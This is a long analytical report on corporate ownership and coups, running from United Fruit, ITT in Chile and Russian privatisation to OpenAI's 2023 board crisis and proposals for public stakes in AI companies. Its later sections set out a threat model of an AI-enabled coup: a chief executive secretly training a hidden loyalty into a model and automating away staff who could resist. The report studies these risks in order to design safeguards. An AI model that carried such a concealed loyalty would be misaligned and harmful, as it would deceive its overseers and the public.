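United Fruit's shareholders had once rebelled because they were losing money. In the early 1930s, after the share price had collapsed, the large shareholder Samuel Zemurray collected other owners' votes and took control of the company from its managers. Shareholders did not have that motive to oppose the campaign against Árbenz, which was meant to recover valuable land, and they knew less about it because most of the work with the CIA was secret.

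### ITT in Chile

The International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation (ITT) was a large American conglomerate with no controlling family. Harold Geneen, a hired manager, ran it. ITT owned 70% of Chile's telephone company, an investment it valued at about $150 million and expected to lose if the socialist Salvador Allende became president.

A US Senate committee under Frank Church reported in 1975 that ITT had given at least $350,000 to Allende's conservative opponent in the 1970 election. The CIA advised the company on how to deliver the money, and other American businesses contributed a similar amount. Allende won the most votes but not a majority, so Chile's congress had to confirm him. John McCone, an ITT director who had once headed the CIA, told another Senate inquiry in 1973 that Geneen had then been willing to give $1 million towards an American plan to stop Allende.

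The US government didn't take ITT's million dollars, and Allende took office in November 1970. His government took over management of the telephone company in September 1971. The following month, ITT sent the White House 18 proposals for economic and political pressure to bring him down. Chile's armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. The Church committee found extensive US efforts against him, including an attempt to provoke a coup in 1970, but no hard evidence that the United States directly assisted the 1973 coup. In 1974 the military government agreed to pay ITT about $125 million for its property.

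Shareholders could not have read about the company's plans until March 1972, when the columnist Jack Anderson published some of its internal papers. This was about 18 months after Geneen's offer and 18 months before the coup, so they had time to act. The company's size and many owners had not stopped a few executives from negotiating with an intelligence agency in its name, and Geneen remained chief executive until 1977 despite the publicity.

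### Share prices after secret decisions

Many of the US government files that record the dates of its coup plans are now public. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) compared those dates with the share prices of companies that had lost property to the targeted governments. They studied operations in Iran, Guatemala, the Congo, Cuba and Chile.

Dube and colleagues set conditions for which coups to study, rather than simply choosing ones from which a company had profited. Naked Capitalism's *How Much Are the NSA and CIA Front Running Markets?* (2013) quotes two of these conditions. There had to be a timeline from the CIA, or one based on an original CIA document, and the secret planning had to include at least one authorisation by an intelligence agency or a head of state. These conditions let them study the days after an authorisation, when the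 public still knew nothing, separately from the days after the coup.

A company that had lost all its property to nationalisation had an average cumulative abnormal return of 9% in the four days after a secret authorisation, and more than 13% after 16 days. If the effect is proportional to the share of assets lost, a company that had lost a tenth of its assets would have gained about 0.9% in the first four days.

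The secret authorisations accounted for more of the total rise in share prices than the coups did. This may be because some traders had already bought shares in expectation of a coup, which left prices less room to rise when it came. Dube and colleagues found no effect for the operations against Cuba, which were widely publicised and badly carried out. They think this suggests that the other gains came from credible private information. The Cuba result also makes a general flaw in their method less likely, because such a flaw should have produced gains in that case too.

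The gains show that shareholders in these companies had a financial interest in the coups. Traders evidently expected friendlier governments to return the land that foreign governments had taken from the companies, which would make the owners richer. An AI company that helped a president seize power at home would be hoping for contracts and favours rather than the return of property, so the connected German companies are a closer comparison.

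The price gains are very weak evidence of what most shareholders knew. A few traders with inside information can move a price, and they have to buy from other owners. The owners who sold were giving up shares that were about to become more valuable, so they presumably did not know about the authorisation. If all the owners had known, hardly anyone would have sold at the old price, and the price would have jumped at once. The gain grew from 9% after four days to 13% after 16, which is more consistent with information that spread gradually. Robert Clive's agents had profited similarly in 1766 by buying East India Company stock before news of Bengal's revenues reached London.

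The prices also don't show who leaked the information. It may have come from officials, from executives working with the CIA, or from friends of either. None of them needed to own many shares beforehand or to cast a shareholder vote.

Even an alert investor would struggle to recognise an unexplained rise in a company's shares as a warning of a coup. A single company's shares can rise by 9% in four days because of a takeover rumour or a good harvest, and in August 1953 nobody who didn't know the secret could have known that United Fruit's rise pointed to a coup.

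## Russia after 1992: shares for citizens and workers, then renewed concentration

The shareholders of the East India Company, IG Farben and United Fruit had mostly bought their shares as investments. In the 1990s, Russia distributed shares to nearly every citizen and to the workers of thousands of state enterprises. These owners had more reason than most investors to care how their companies behaved, because the workers depended on the companies for their jobs and all of them lived under the government those companies could influence. But managers kept control of most companies, and a few businessmen acquired some of the most valuable ones. In 2001, a partly privatised gas company took over a television channel that had angered the government.

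The Russian case shows how long wide ownership lasted and how little control came with it. Nobody used a company to seize the Russian state in these years, so the case is not evidence on whether wide ownership prevents a coup.

### Vouchers for citizens and a majority for insiders

Anatoly Chubais took charge of Russia's state property committee in October 1991. By then managers and workers effectively controlled state enterprises, and their allies controlled parliament. Chubais had to offer managers and workers enough to stop them from blocking privatisation, as Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) explain in *Privatizing Russia*. Boycko was one of Chubais's main advisers, so he was partly assessing his own work.

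Between October 1992 and January 1993, about 150 million Russians could each collect a voucher from a savings bank for 25 roubles, or five American cents. People collected nearly 97% of the vouchers. They could sell them, put them into an investment fund or exchange them for shares at a company's auction. The average company auctioned about 22% of its shares for 5,300 vouchers, so one voucher bought roughly 1/24,000 of the company.

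The workers and managers took their own shares first, under one of three options.

| Option | What workers and managers could get | Companies that chose it by July 1993 |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 25% for workers, free but without votes; 5% for top managers at a low price; another 10% at a discount | 21.0% |
| 2 | 51% for workers and managers together, with votes, at a low price | 77.8% |
| 3 | Up to 40% for managers, very cheaply, if they promised to avoid bankruptcy | 1.3% |

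Most workforces chose the 51% option, usually because they feared outsiders would otherwise gain control. The price was 1.7 times the value of the company's assets in its July 1992 accounts, and inflation soon made the shares very cheap. By October 1993, companies employing almost a third of Russia's industrial workers had been privatised.

The reformers also had a political aim. They expected shareholders to oppose government interference in companies because it would reduce their profits, much as Bostrom expects influential shareholders to resist the nationalisation of an AI company. In a referendum in April 1993, regions that had privatised more gave President Boris Yeltsin more support, at least where privatisation was well under way. But Boycko and colleagues acknowledge that regions in favour of reform may have both privatised faster and voted for him.

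People can want their property protected without wanting the president's power limited. In September 1993, Yeltsin dissolved parliament, although the constitution gave him no authority to, and two weeks later the army shelled its building. By early November the price of a voucher had more than doubled, to over $20. Boycko and colleagues suggest that property seemed safer without that parliament, which had resisted the reforms. Yeltsin called new elections and, unlike Hitler, did not abolish competing parties, but in both Germany and Russia the price of shares or vouchers rose after the leader removed a check on his power.

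### Who owned the companies

Nobody kept complete records of who owned the new companies. Two researchers at the property committee, Joseph Blasi and Katharina Pistor, surveyed the managers of 55 companies in 1993. In Blasi's survey, insiders held 70% of the average company (about 53% for ordinary workers and 17% for managers), outsiders held 14% and the government 16%. Pistor's companies were larger, and insiders held about 61% of them. In The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), an adviser to the reformers put employees' share of 16,000 large companies at about 40% and managers' share at a fifth.

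Employees soon began to lose their majority stakes. Blasi's research, summarised by the National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO, 1995), found that about two-thirds of state enterprises with more than 200 workers had become majority employee-owned. By June 1995 the proportion had fallen to 55–60%, and Blasi expected it to settle at 10–20%. *Kremlin Capitalism*, his book with Maya Kroumova and Douglas Kruse, is based on years of fieldwork and, according to NCEO's *New Book on Employee Ownership in Russia* (1996), hundreds of interviews with managers.

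By the early 2000s, managers or outside businessmen held controlling blocks of shares in many of these companies. The most powerful became known as oligarchs, which *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2006) defines as businessmen with enough resources to influence national politics.

### Why worker majorities rarely controlled managers

Workers held 53% of the votes in the average company Blasi studied, enough to outvote everyone else. But managers collected many of those votes before shareholder meetings, either informally or by having workers place their shares in a trust. These trusts helped the managers rather than the workers, although a trust can help thousands of small owners act together, which is otherwise difficult. Several managers survived takeover attempts only because the workers supported them.

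Managers threatened to dismiss workers who didn't vote with them. Losing a job could also mean losing a kindergarten place or medical care, which many companies still provided. The unions were little help because, as Kryvoi points out in *Employee Ownership and Corporate Governance*, they had traditionally been tools of management.

Some workers probably supported their managers willingly, in return for the managers keeping staff the company didn't need. Kryvoi found that the employee buyouts reduced unemployment and helped prevent major social conflicts, although they lowered productivity and weakened oversight of managers. In Poland, by contrast, workers' collectives often acted as a counterweight to managers, so employees with a say in their company do not always defer to its managers.

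Some managers also interfered with shareholder votes. Some refused to enter share purchases in the company's register, so the buyers could not vote. Others rigged the count or physically threatened challengers at the meeting. Some illegally changed the company's charter from one vote per share to one vote per shareholder, the rule the East India Company had used to limit its richest owners. In a Russian factory, this rule let a manager with a thousand obedient worker-shareholders outvote an investor who owned a fifth of the company.

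Workers who needed cash could sell their shares, and managers were keen to buy, sometimes with money borrowed from the company. At auction prices, Russian manufacturers were worth only about $100 per employee, compared with about $100,000 in the United States. An average worker's shares were therefore worth about $53, or roughly a month's wages. Managers had usually received between 5% and 10% of their company at a discount, so the 17% they held in Blasi's survey suggests they were already buying many more shares.

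These prices were low partly because shareholders were weak. At auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion, which outdated factories could not explain. Boycko and colleagues concluded that buyers expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99% of the value before outside shareholders received anything. When shareholders' votes couldn't restrain a manager, the manager could buy their shares cheaply and become even harder to remove.

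Outside investors with large stakes challenged managers. A Russian graduate of Harvard Business School bought 6% of his former employer, the Vladimir Tractor Works, and tried to become its chief executive, but lost to the incumbent. In the Primorsky region on the Pacific coast, shareholders voted out a couple of managers, and the regional government then temporarily stopped privatisation.

Citizens who put their vouchers into investment funds had professionals to act for them. By mid-1993 about 550 funds had 12 million shareholders and had collected a sixth of all vouchers. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 funds for *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* and found that the funds had relatively little influence over the companies they invested in, because insiders dominated those companies.

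### Loans for shares

In 1995 the government was desperate for money. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatisation that year but had received only $36 million by September, and parliament had banned it from selling its stakes in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that businessmen lend the government money and manage some of its shares as security. If the government hadn't repaid them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit.

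The government borrowed about $800 million against its shares in 12 companies and never repaid the loans. The lenders then sold the shares, usually to themselves. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) describes the first auction, held in November 1995 in the Siberian town of Surgut, for the right to lend against 40% of the oil company Surgutneftegaz. The local airport closed that day, the organisers excluded one of the three bidders because of its paperwork, and the company's own pension fund won.

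| Company | Part of the company | Loan | Winner | Estimated discount from October 1995 market value |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | $159 million | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 45% |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | $170 million | Vladimir Potanin | 13% |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | $100 million | Boris Berezovsky | 16% |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | $88 million | Its existing managers | 69% |
| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | $35 million | Its existing managers | 89% |

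The timing gave the lenders a strong interest in Yeltsin's re-election. They made their loans before the June 1996 presidential election but could sell the shares only afterwards. Many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win and cancel the deals without compensation. According to one of Berezovsky's associates, the investor George Soros advised Berezovsky not to take part and offered to bet a hundred to one that this would happen. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme.

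Treisman accepts that the government probably wanted to win businessmen's support but doubts that it needed the auctions to do so. Businessmen already had good reason to fear a Communist president. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions, yet his television channel, NTV, campaigned for Yeltsin.

### How much the auctions mattered

At the time, The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans for Buddies* accused the government's friends of grabbing state assets while they could. According to Mining Journal, Potanin later told the Financial Times that the alternative was to leave Soviet-era managers in charge and "forget efficiency forever".

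Treisman agrees that the auctions appeared corrupt but argues that critics have exaggerated their economic importance. The auctioned shares were worth only 8% to 10% of Russia's stock market. Even the 12 companies' total revenues were less than 9% of the country's GDP. Soviet-era managers gained the most. Those at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz received discounts worth about $542 million, compared with $185 million for Khodorkovsky, Potanin and Berezovsky together. In 2008, only eight of Russia's 87 billionaires had been involved in the scheme.

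He also found that between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62% at the oil companies that oligarchs had bought through the scheme, compared with 46% at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz and 15% at three state-owned companies. Before this growth, the new owners had squeezed out small shareholders, for instance by issuing more shares to dilute their holdings.

His figures are convincing about the scheme's size and the companies' performance, but less convincing about the price. He notes that governments commonly sell shares at discounts of around a third, so the oligarchs' discounts were not unusual. But market prices in 1995 reflected what people would pay for a small holding in a company whose managers might cheat them. A buyer who expected to take control should have been willing to pay more, so the true discounts were probably larger.

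Even a small part of the economy can have a large effect on politics. The government gave a few men with banks and media businesses the prospect of fortunes that depended on Yeltsin's victory. Yeltsin won an election rather than seizing power, but a president planning an AI-enabled coup could use the same method. For example, he might promise the owners of an AI company a large stake in state property that they would receive only if he stayed in office.

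### Gazprom and the takeover of NTV

Gazprom, the gas monopoly, was Russia's most valuable company, and its privatisation spread the shares widely. The government gave away 58.9% of them for vouchers. Within that total, workers received 15% of the company's shares, Gazprom sold 33.9% in auctions around the country, and Gazprom itself received 10%. It later sold this 10% very cheaply to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its top executives.

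The state kept about two-fifths of Gazprom, enough to supervise its managers closely, but the government let the company's chief executive, Rem Vyakhirev, manage the state's shares in trust. The prime minister at the time, Viktor Chernomyrdin, was Vyakhirev's predecessor at Gazprom. Vyakhirev also arranged the rules so that the board, on which he sat, could replace him only by a unanimous vote.

Gazprom became important to the freedom of the press because it had lent money to Gusinsky's company, Media-Most, which controlled NTV. In the autumn of 1999, explosions in apartment buildings killed hundreds of people. In March 2000, shortly before the presidential election, NTV broadcast an investigation into a failed bombing in Ryazan. It blamed the security service that Vladimir Putin, the leading candidate, had headed before he became prime minister. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, NTV's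 general manager later recalled that the press minister, Mikhail Lesin, had told him the channel had "crossed the line".

After Putin won the election, the police arrested Gusinsky in June on a charge of embezzling state property and released him three days later, after he agreed to sell Media-Most, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case*. Two newspapers then published what they said was a secret agreement in which Lesin guaranteed Gusinsky's safety and freedom to travel if he sold the company to Gazprom, according to The Irish Times' *Company with Kremlin links tries to take over anti-Putin media group*.

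The sale did not go through as agreed, and the dispute went to court. Gazprom owned only 46% of NTV, but a court froze the votes on a 19% stake that belonged to Media-Most, which gave Gazprom about 57% of the remaining votes. At a shareholders' meeting on 3 April 2001, Gazprom removed Gusinsky and his managing director from the board. CPJ's *Gazprom completes NTV takeover* (2001) reported that the new general director, the American banker Boris Jordan, promised not to interfere with editorial policy.

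NTV's journalists refused to recognise the new management and occupied the offices. According to CPJ's *Gazprom occupies NTV headquarters* (2001), Jordan arrived with a court order at 3:30 a.m. on 14 April, and security guards hired by Gazprom took over the control room. Most of the journalists left the channel.

Gazprom insisted that its takeover of NTV was strictly a business matter. It had lent Media-Most more than $300 million in 1998 and accused Gusinsky of misrepresenting his company's assets, according to PBS (2001). The Moscow Times' *NTV Takeover Not Celebrated* recalls that Gazprom took over NTV because of a $210 million debt. Jamestown Foundation's *Gazprom-Appointed Managers Take Over NTV* reported that another $262 million was due that July. Many of Gusinsky's former staff saw the takeover as punishment for criticising Putin and as part of a wider government campaign against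 independent media.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a government that wants to silence a channel benefits if the channel has unpaid debts. But an ordinary lender can't offer a debtor protection from prosecution. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Gusinsky in 2004. According to The Moscow Times' *Gusinsky Ruling Leads to a Slippery Slope*, the court condemned the use of "a politically motivated criminal case" to make him give up his companies. The ruling is strong evidence of political pressure in 2000, though it doesn't settle whether the debts alone would have justified the takeover in 2001.

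The government could act against NTV through Gazprom, without nationalising the channel or passing a law against it. Private owners held most of Gazprom's shares, but they had no vote on whether the company should enforce the debts it was owed. An American president could likewise use a public stake to influence an AI company, unless the fund that held the stake had strong safeguards against political interference.

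### Ownership rules, courts and economic collapse

Legal scholars disagree about how much to blame the design of Russia's privatisation. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), who had supported rapid mass privatisation, concluded in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* that such privatisation was likely to lead to massive self-dealing in a country without good institutions to control it. Fox and Heller, in *Lessons from Fiascos in Russian Corporate Governance*, attribute the failures of corporate governance to the initial structure of privatisation.

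Both explanations have some merit. The rules for distributing shares put workers and managers into one voting group, although the workers depended on the managers for their jobs. The rules also let workers sell their shares freely and left the state with large stakes that politicians could use. The reformers had considered giving large holdings to investment funds, as Poland planned to do. They decided against it partly because they feared that politicians would control the funds and partly because managers would have resisted.

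The law failed to prevent rigged votes, unrecorded purchases and threats at meetings. Better courts could have punished these abuses, and independent registrars could have kept the shareholder lists. The economic collapse made workers more afraid of dismissal and more willing to sell, and it left the government so short of money that it accepted Potanin's offer.

With stronger institutions, Russian workers might still have sold their shares, but to different buyers. Employee ownership also faded quickly in Slovenia, where the shares more often ended up with investment funds. Workers anywhere who hold nearly all their savings in one company have good reason to sell some of its shares. So even in countries with stronger law, wide ownership would probably shrink unless the rules limited sales, though sellers might get a fairer price.

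Employees of an AI company are much richer than Russian factory workers were, and secret ballots and independent trustees could protect them from retaliation. They might still hesitate to vote against a chief executive on whom the value of their shares depended. Even strong courts protect shareholders only while judges remain independent. If plotters already controlled the courts, judges could freeze their opponents' votes, as a Russian court did at NTV.

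## OpenAI in 2023 and after: what employee ownership did

Russian workers often held most of the votes in their companies and still couldn't control the managers. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees forced the board to take back the chief executive within five days of dismissing him, even though they had no votes. Many of them owned a claim on OpenAI's profits, which gave them a reason to care about the dispute, but they won because OpenAI couldn't operate without them.

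In 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Employees held units in the subsidiary that entitled them to part of its profits, and Microsoft was its largest investor. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a say in who sat on the nonprofit's board. The directors chose their own successors and had a legal duty to pursue the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

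### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Four of the six directors made the decision: three outsiders and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day.

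Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, she pushed to bring Altman and Brockman back, and by Sunday the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated them and resigned. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that, according to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff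 revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed.

The directors gave way late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned, and three of the four people who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

### Why 747 people signed

Many employees were about to become rich by selling their shares. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) reported that the dismissal had put the deal in doubt. The sale resumed after Altman returned. Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock and perhaps more. Split equally among 770 people, $1 billion would have been about $1.3 million each,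 though staff held very different amounts and other investors could sell too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported in February that the sale was complete.

The sale gave employees a strong reason to want the dispute settled quickly and Altman reinstated, because investors wanted him back. But leaving for Microsoft would probably have prevented the sale, so their threat to leave made financial sense only if the directors were likely to back down.

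Some of the signatories were certainly loyal to Altman, but later testimony shows that people who distrusted him also wanted him back. In co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in 2026, Murati testified that Altman had been "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that she had still wanted him to stay as chief executive and thought that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

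Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before voting to dismiss him, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Three days after the vote, he wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. He had a financial stake in the company then and when he testified, which could have biased his account. Still, he and Murati both acted as if they did not fully trust Altman.

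The directors made it hard for others to support them. Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spent a good part of his two and a half hours of testimony on that weekend (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella said he "never got clarity" about Altman's lack of candour and called the dismissal "amateur city".

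OpenAI's remaining executives had asked the directors to resign. According to the staff's letter, the board replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Directors with a duty to humanity rather than to investors could defend that view, but it would have horrified people whose jobs, savings and research were all in the company.

Fear that OpenAI would collapse probably explains more signatures than any other motive, because employees could share it whatever they thought of Altman. The research scientist Noam Brown posted that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). That prediction became more believable with every signature. Once 500 people had signed, anyone who refused risked being left at a company with few other employees, so the last 250 signatures are weaker evidence of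 what people believed than the first 500. Soldiers facing a coup make a similar calculation when they join the side they expect to win.

### The same power can protect a plotter

The directors had undisputed authority to dismiss Altman, but their decision failed because almost nobody would work for them afterwards. Altman's power didn't come from ownership either. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and told Vanity Fair that he has only "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment (interview described in Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He now regrets not taking shares, partly because having none made people trust him less. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true".

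Employees are better placed than outside shareholders to stop a coup plot. They work with the models, so some of them might notice a secret loyalty during training. OpenAI's staff took one day to reach a nearly unanimous position, while a shareholder vote can take months. Employees also carry out a board's orders, or refuse to. If 97% of a company's staff refused to work for a chief executive plotting a coup, the plot would be much less likely to succeed.

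But they might equally rescue him. Suppose two engineers tell a board that the chief executive is building a secret loyalty into a model. The evidence is incomplete and publishing it would expose the engineers, so the directors dismiss him with a statement as vague as the one OpenAI issued. The staff like him, their shares are about to lose most of their value, and a large investor offers them all jobs. A week later he is reinstated, with a new board whose members owe their seats to his return.

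A board in that position would need to win over the staff almost as soon as it acted. It could show the evidence to a few senior employees whom others trust, or hire an outside investigator before the dismissal. OpenAI commissioned an independent review only after Altman had returned. Stokel-Walker notes that the reviewers found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

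The staff's threat to leave also depended on Microsoft, which had the money and compute to employ them all. If one company had a long lead over its rivals, its employees would have nowhere comparable to go, and a plotter could more easily ignore a threat to leave.

### Shares as a reason to keep quiet

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. It forbade them ever to criticise the company, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars. One termination letter gave the recipient 60 days to sign in order to keep it (reproduced in mhlakhani, 2024).

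Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. According to Business Insider, they gave OpenAI near-arbitrary power over that equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them as a sign that he had known about the provision. His signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause, but other senior executives had signed the exit papers, so the practice did involve senior management.

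OpenAI removed the explicit threat to former employees' equity. It told Vox that it would not cancel the vested equity of those who had signed the standard agreement, and that it would release them from their promise not to criticise the company.

The agreements matter for coups because a former employee may be the first outsider to know about a plot. An engineer who resigned over a suspicious training run would have had to choose between warning others and keeping a fortune in equity. OpenAI gave up nothing to obtain this silence, because it threatened to withhold equity that people had already earned.

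Even without such clauses, owning shares discourages staff from speaking out. An employee who exposes a scandal lowers the value of their own shares and their friends'. Staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so executives can also punish critics by excluding them from sales. A stock market listing would weaken that threat, since employees could eventually sell to anyone. By May 2026 OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. Long-serving staff therefore have far more to lose than they did when they revolted.

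### Who owns OpenAI and who chooses its directors

OpenAI reorganised its ownership in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is. Investors and employees exchanged their old claims for ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership stakes at the time.

| Owner | Part of OpenAI Group, October 2025 | Power over its directors |
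|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints all of them and can remove them at any time |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Can vote to remove them |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | Can vote to remove them |

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company's $500 billion valuation. The Foundation could also receive more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that includes a former OpenAI employee. That would be a little under a quarter of the $852 billion valuation, so new investors have probably diluted the Foundation somewhat.

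Dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from a special class of stock called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's approval to create new shares that vote for directors, except in connection with acquisitions. Like Anthropic, OpenAI could sell shares to millions of people without letting them choose the board.

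Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation would choose the replacements. If every share has one vote and two-thirds of all shares must agree, the other owners would need about nine-tenths of their votes to remove a director whom the Foundation supported, and Microsoft alone could block the removal. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the 47% belongs to staff, but even all of it would fall well short of two-thirds.

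The Foundation's directors could therefore do what the nonprofit's board did in 2023. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described a repeat as possible in theory but extremely unlikely, because Altman had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. Most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, so they are largely supervising themselves. David Vélez and Robin Vince, chief executives of companies that are OpenAI customers, joined both boards in 2026. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, serve only on the Foundation's board.

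Dismissing the chief executive may also have become harder. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert, found that the rules adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to agree, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). A simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. OpenAI Group began with six outside directors and has since added Vélez and Vince. If all eight are still serving, any three could block a dismissal. The new rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, when all three outside directors voted against him.

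Musk had asked the court to remove Altman, but the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026. Altman has ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He says the nonprofit will still govern the company after any listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and its safety committee's rights would survive a listing.

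### When the company no longer needs its staff

In 2023, losing 97% of its staff would have stopped almost all of OpenAI's work. If AI systems did 95% of the work, the same walkout would stop less than 5% of it, and the chief executive could let the staff leave for Microsoft.

The loss might be larger than this simple sum if the remaining employees had jobs that nobody else could do, such as approving a training run or repairing the machines. A few dozen such people could be as powerful as 747 employees were in 2023. A chief executive planning a coup would have good reason to automate those jobs first, or to give them to friends.

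Departing staff would also be less valuable to a competitor if AI systems had done most of the recent research, because the resulting knowledge would be in models and records that employees couldn't legally take with them. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers could have taken much of what they knew about building models to Microsoft.

Automation would probably make the employees' shares more valuable, since a company with fewer wages to pay can earn more. The employees could therefore become much richer while losing the power to stop anything by walking out. Their stock would give them the same rights as other shareholders, but at OpenAI those rights are too weak to remove the chief executive.

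Employees who want a lasting say in a company need to get it while the company still depends on them. OpenAI's employees could have demanded one in November 2023, when the board could not counter their threat to quit, but they asked for new directors and the return of two executives.

### Votes and board seats for workers

Davidson and colleagues want employees to keep a say even after AI can replace them, and company law can give them one. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory board, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018, which Congress didn't pass, would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Anthropic's employees already vote on a few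 matters through their Class E shares.

A board seat for employees would bring their knowledge into the board's decisions. Sutskever played something like this role in 2023, although his colleagues had not elected him. He worked under Altman, knew the company well, and helped the outside directors form a majority. He also changed sides within three days, when he saw that the company might fall apart. Directors elected by the staff would have been under even more pressure to change sides.

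Elected directors would usually be a minority and would have to keep much of what they learned confidential. They could demand an audit of a model and vote for it, but they might not be able to tell the staff why. A company could give any two of them the right to order an independent investigation without the other directors' support.

A vote for every employee would be harder to protect from automation. The chief executive decides, directly or through others, who works at the company, and so who can vote. If he cut the staff from 5,000 to 100, he could keep the 100 most loyal to him. The company could let former employees vote for ten years after they leave, but they would soon know less about the company's models, and many would still hold its stock.

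OpenAI's employees would almost certainly have used a vote in November 2023 to keep Altman. A rule requiring employees' consent to dismiss a chief executive would therefore help protect a popular one who was plotting a coup. It would be safer to let a small share of employees, say 5%, force the company to preserve its models and training records and give them to outside auditors. These employees wouldn't first have to convince their colleagues that the chief executive was guilty, and the directors could show the staff the auditors' findings before asking them to accept his dismissal.

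## Proposals for a US public stake in AI companies

OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023 because the company needed them. Most citizens have no such leverage over an AI company, but their government could own shares on their behalf. In June 2026, President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, both called for the public to own part of American AI companies. They mainly wanted people to share in the profits, though Sanders also wanted the public to influence how companies develop AI. A large enough stake could help restrain a company's leaders, but whoever controls the government might also control the stake.

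### The proposals of 2026

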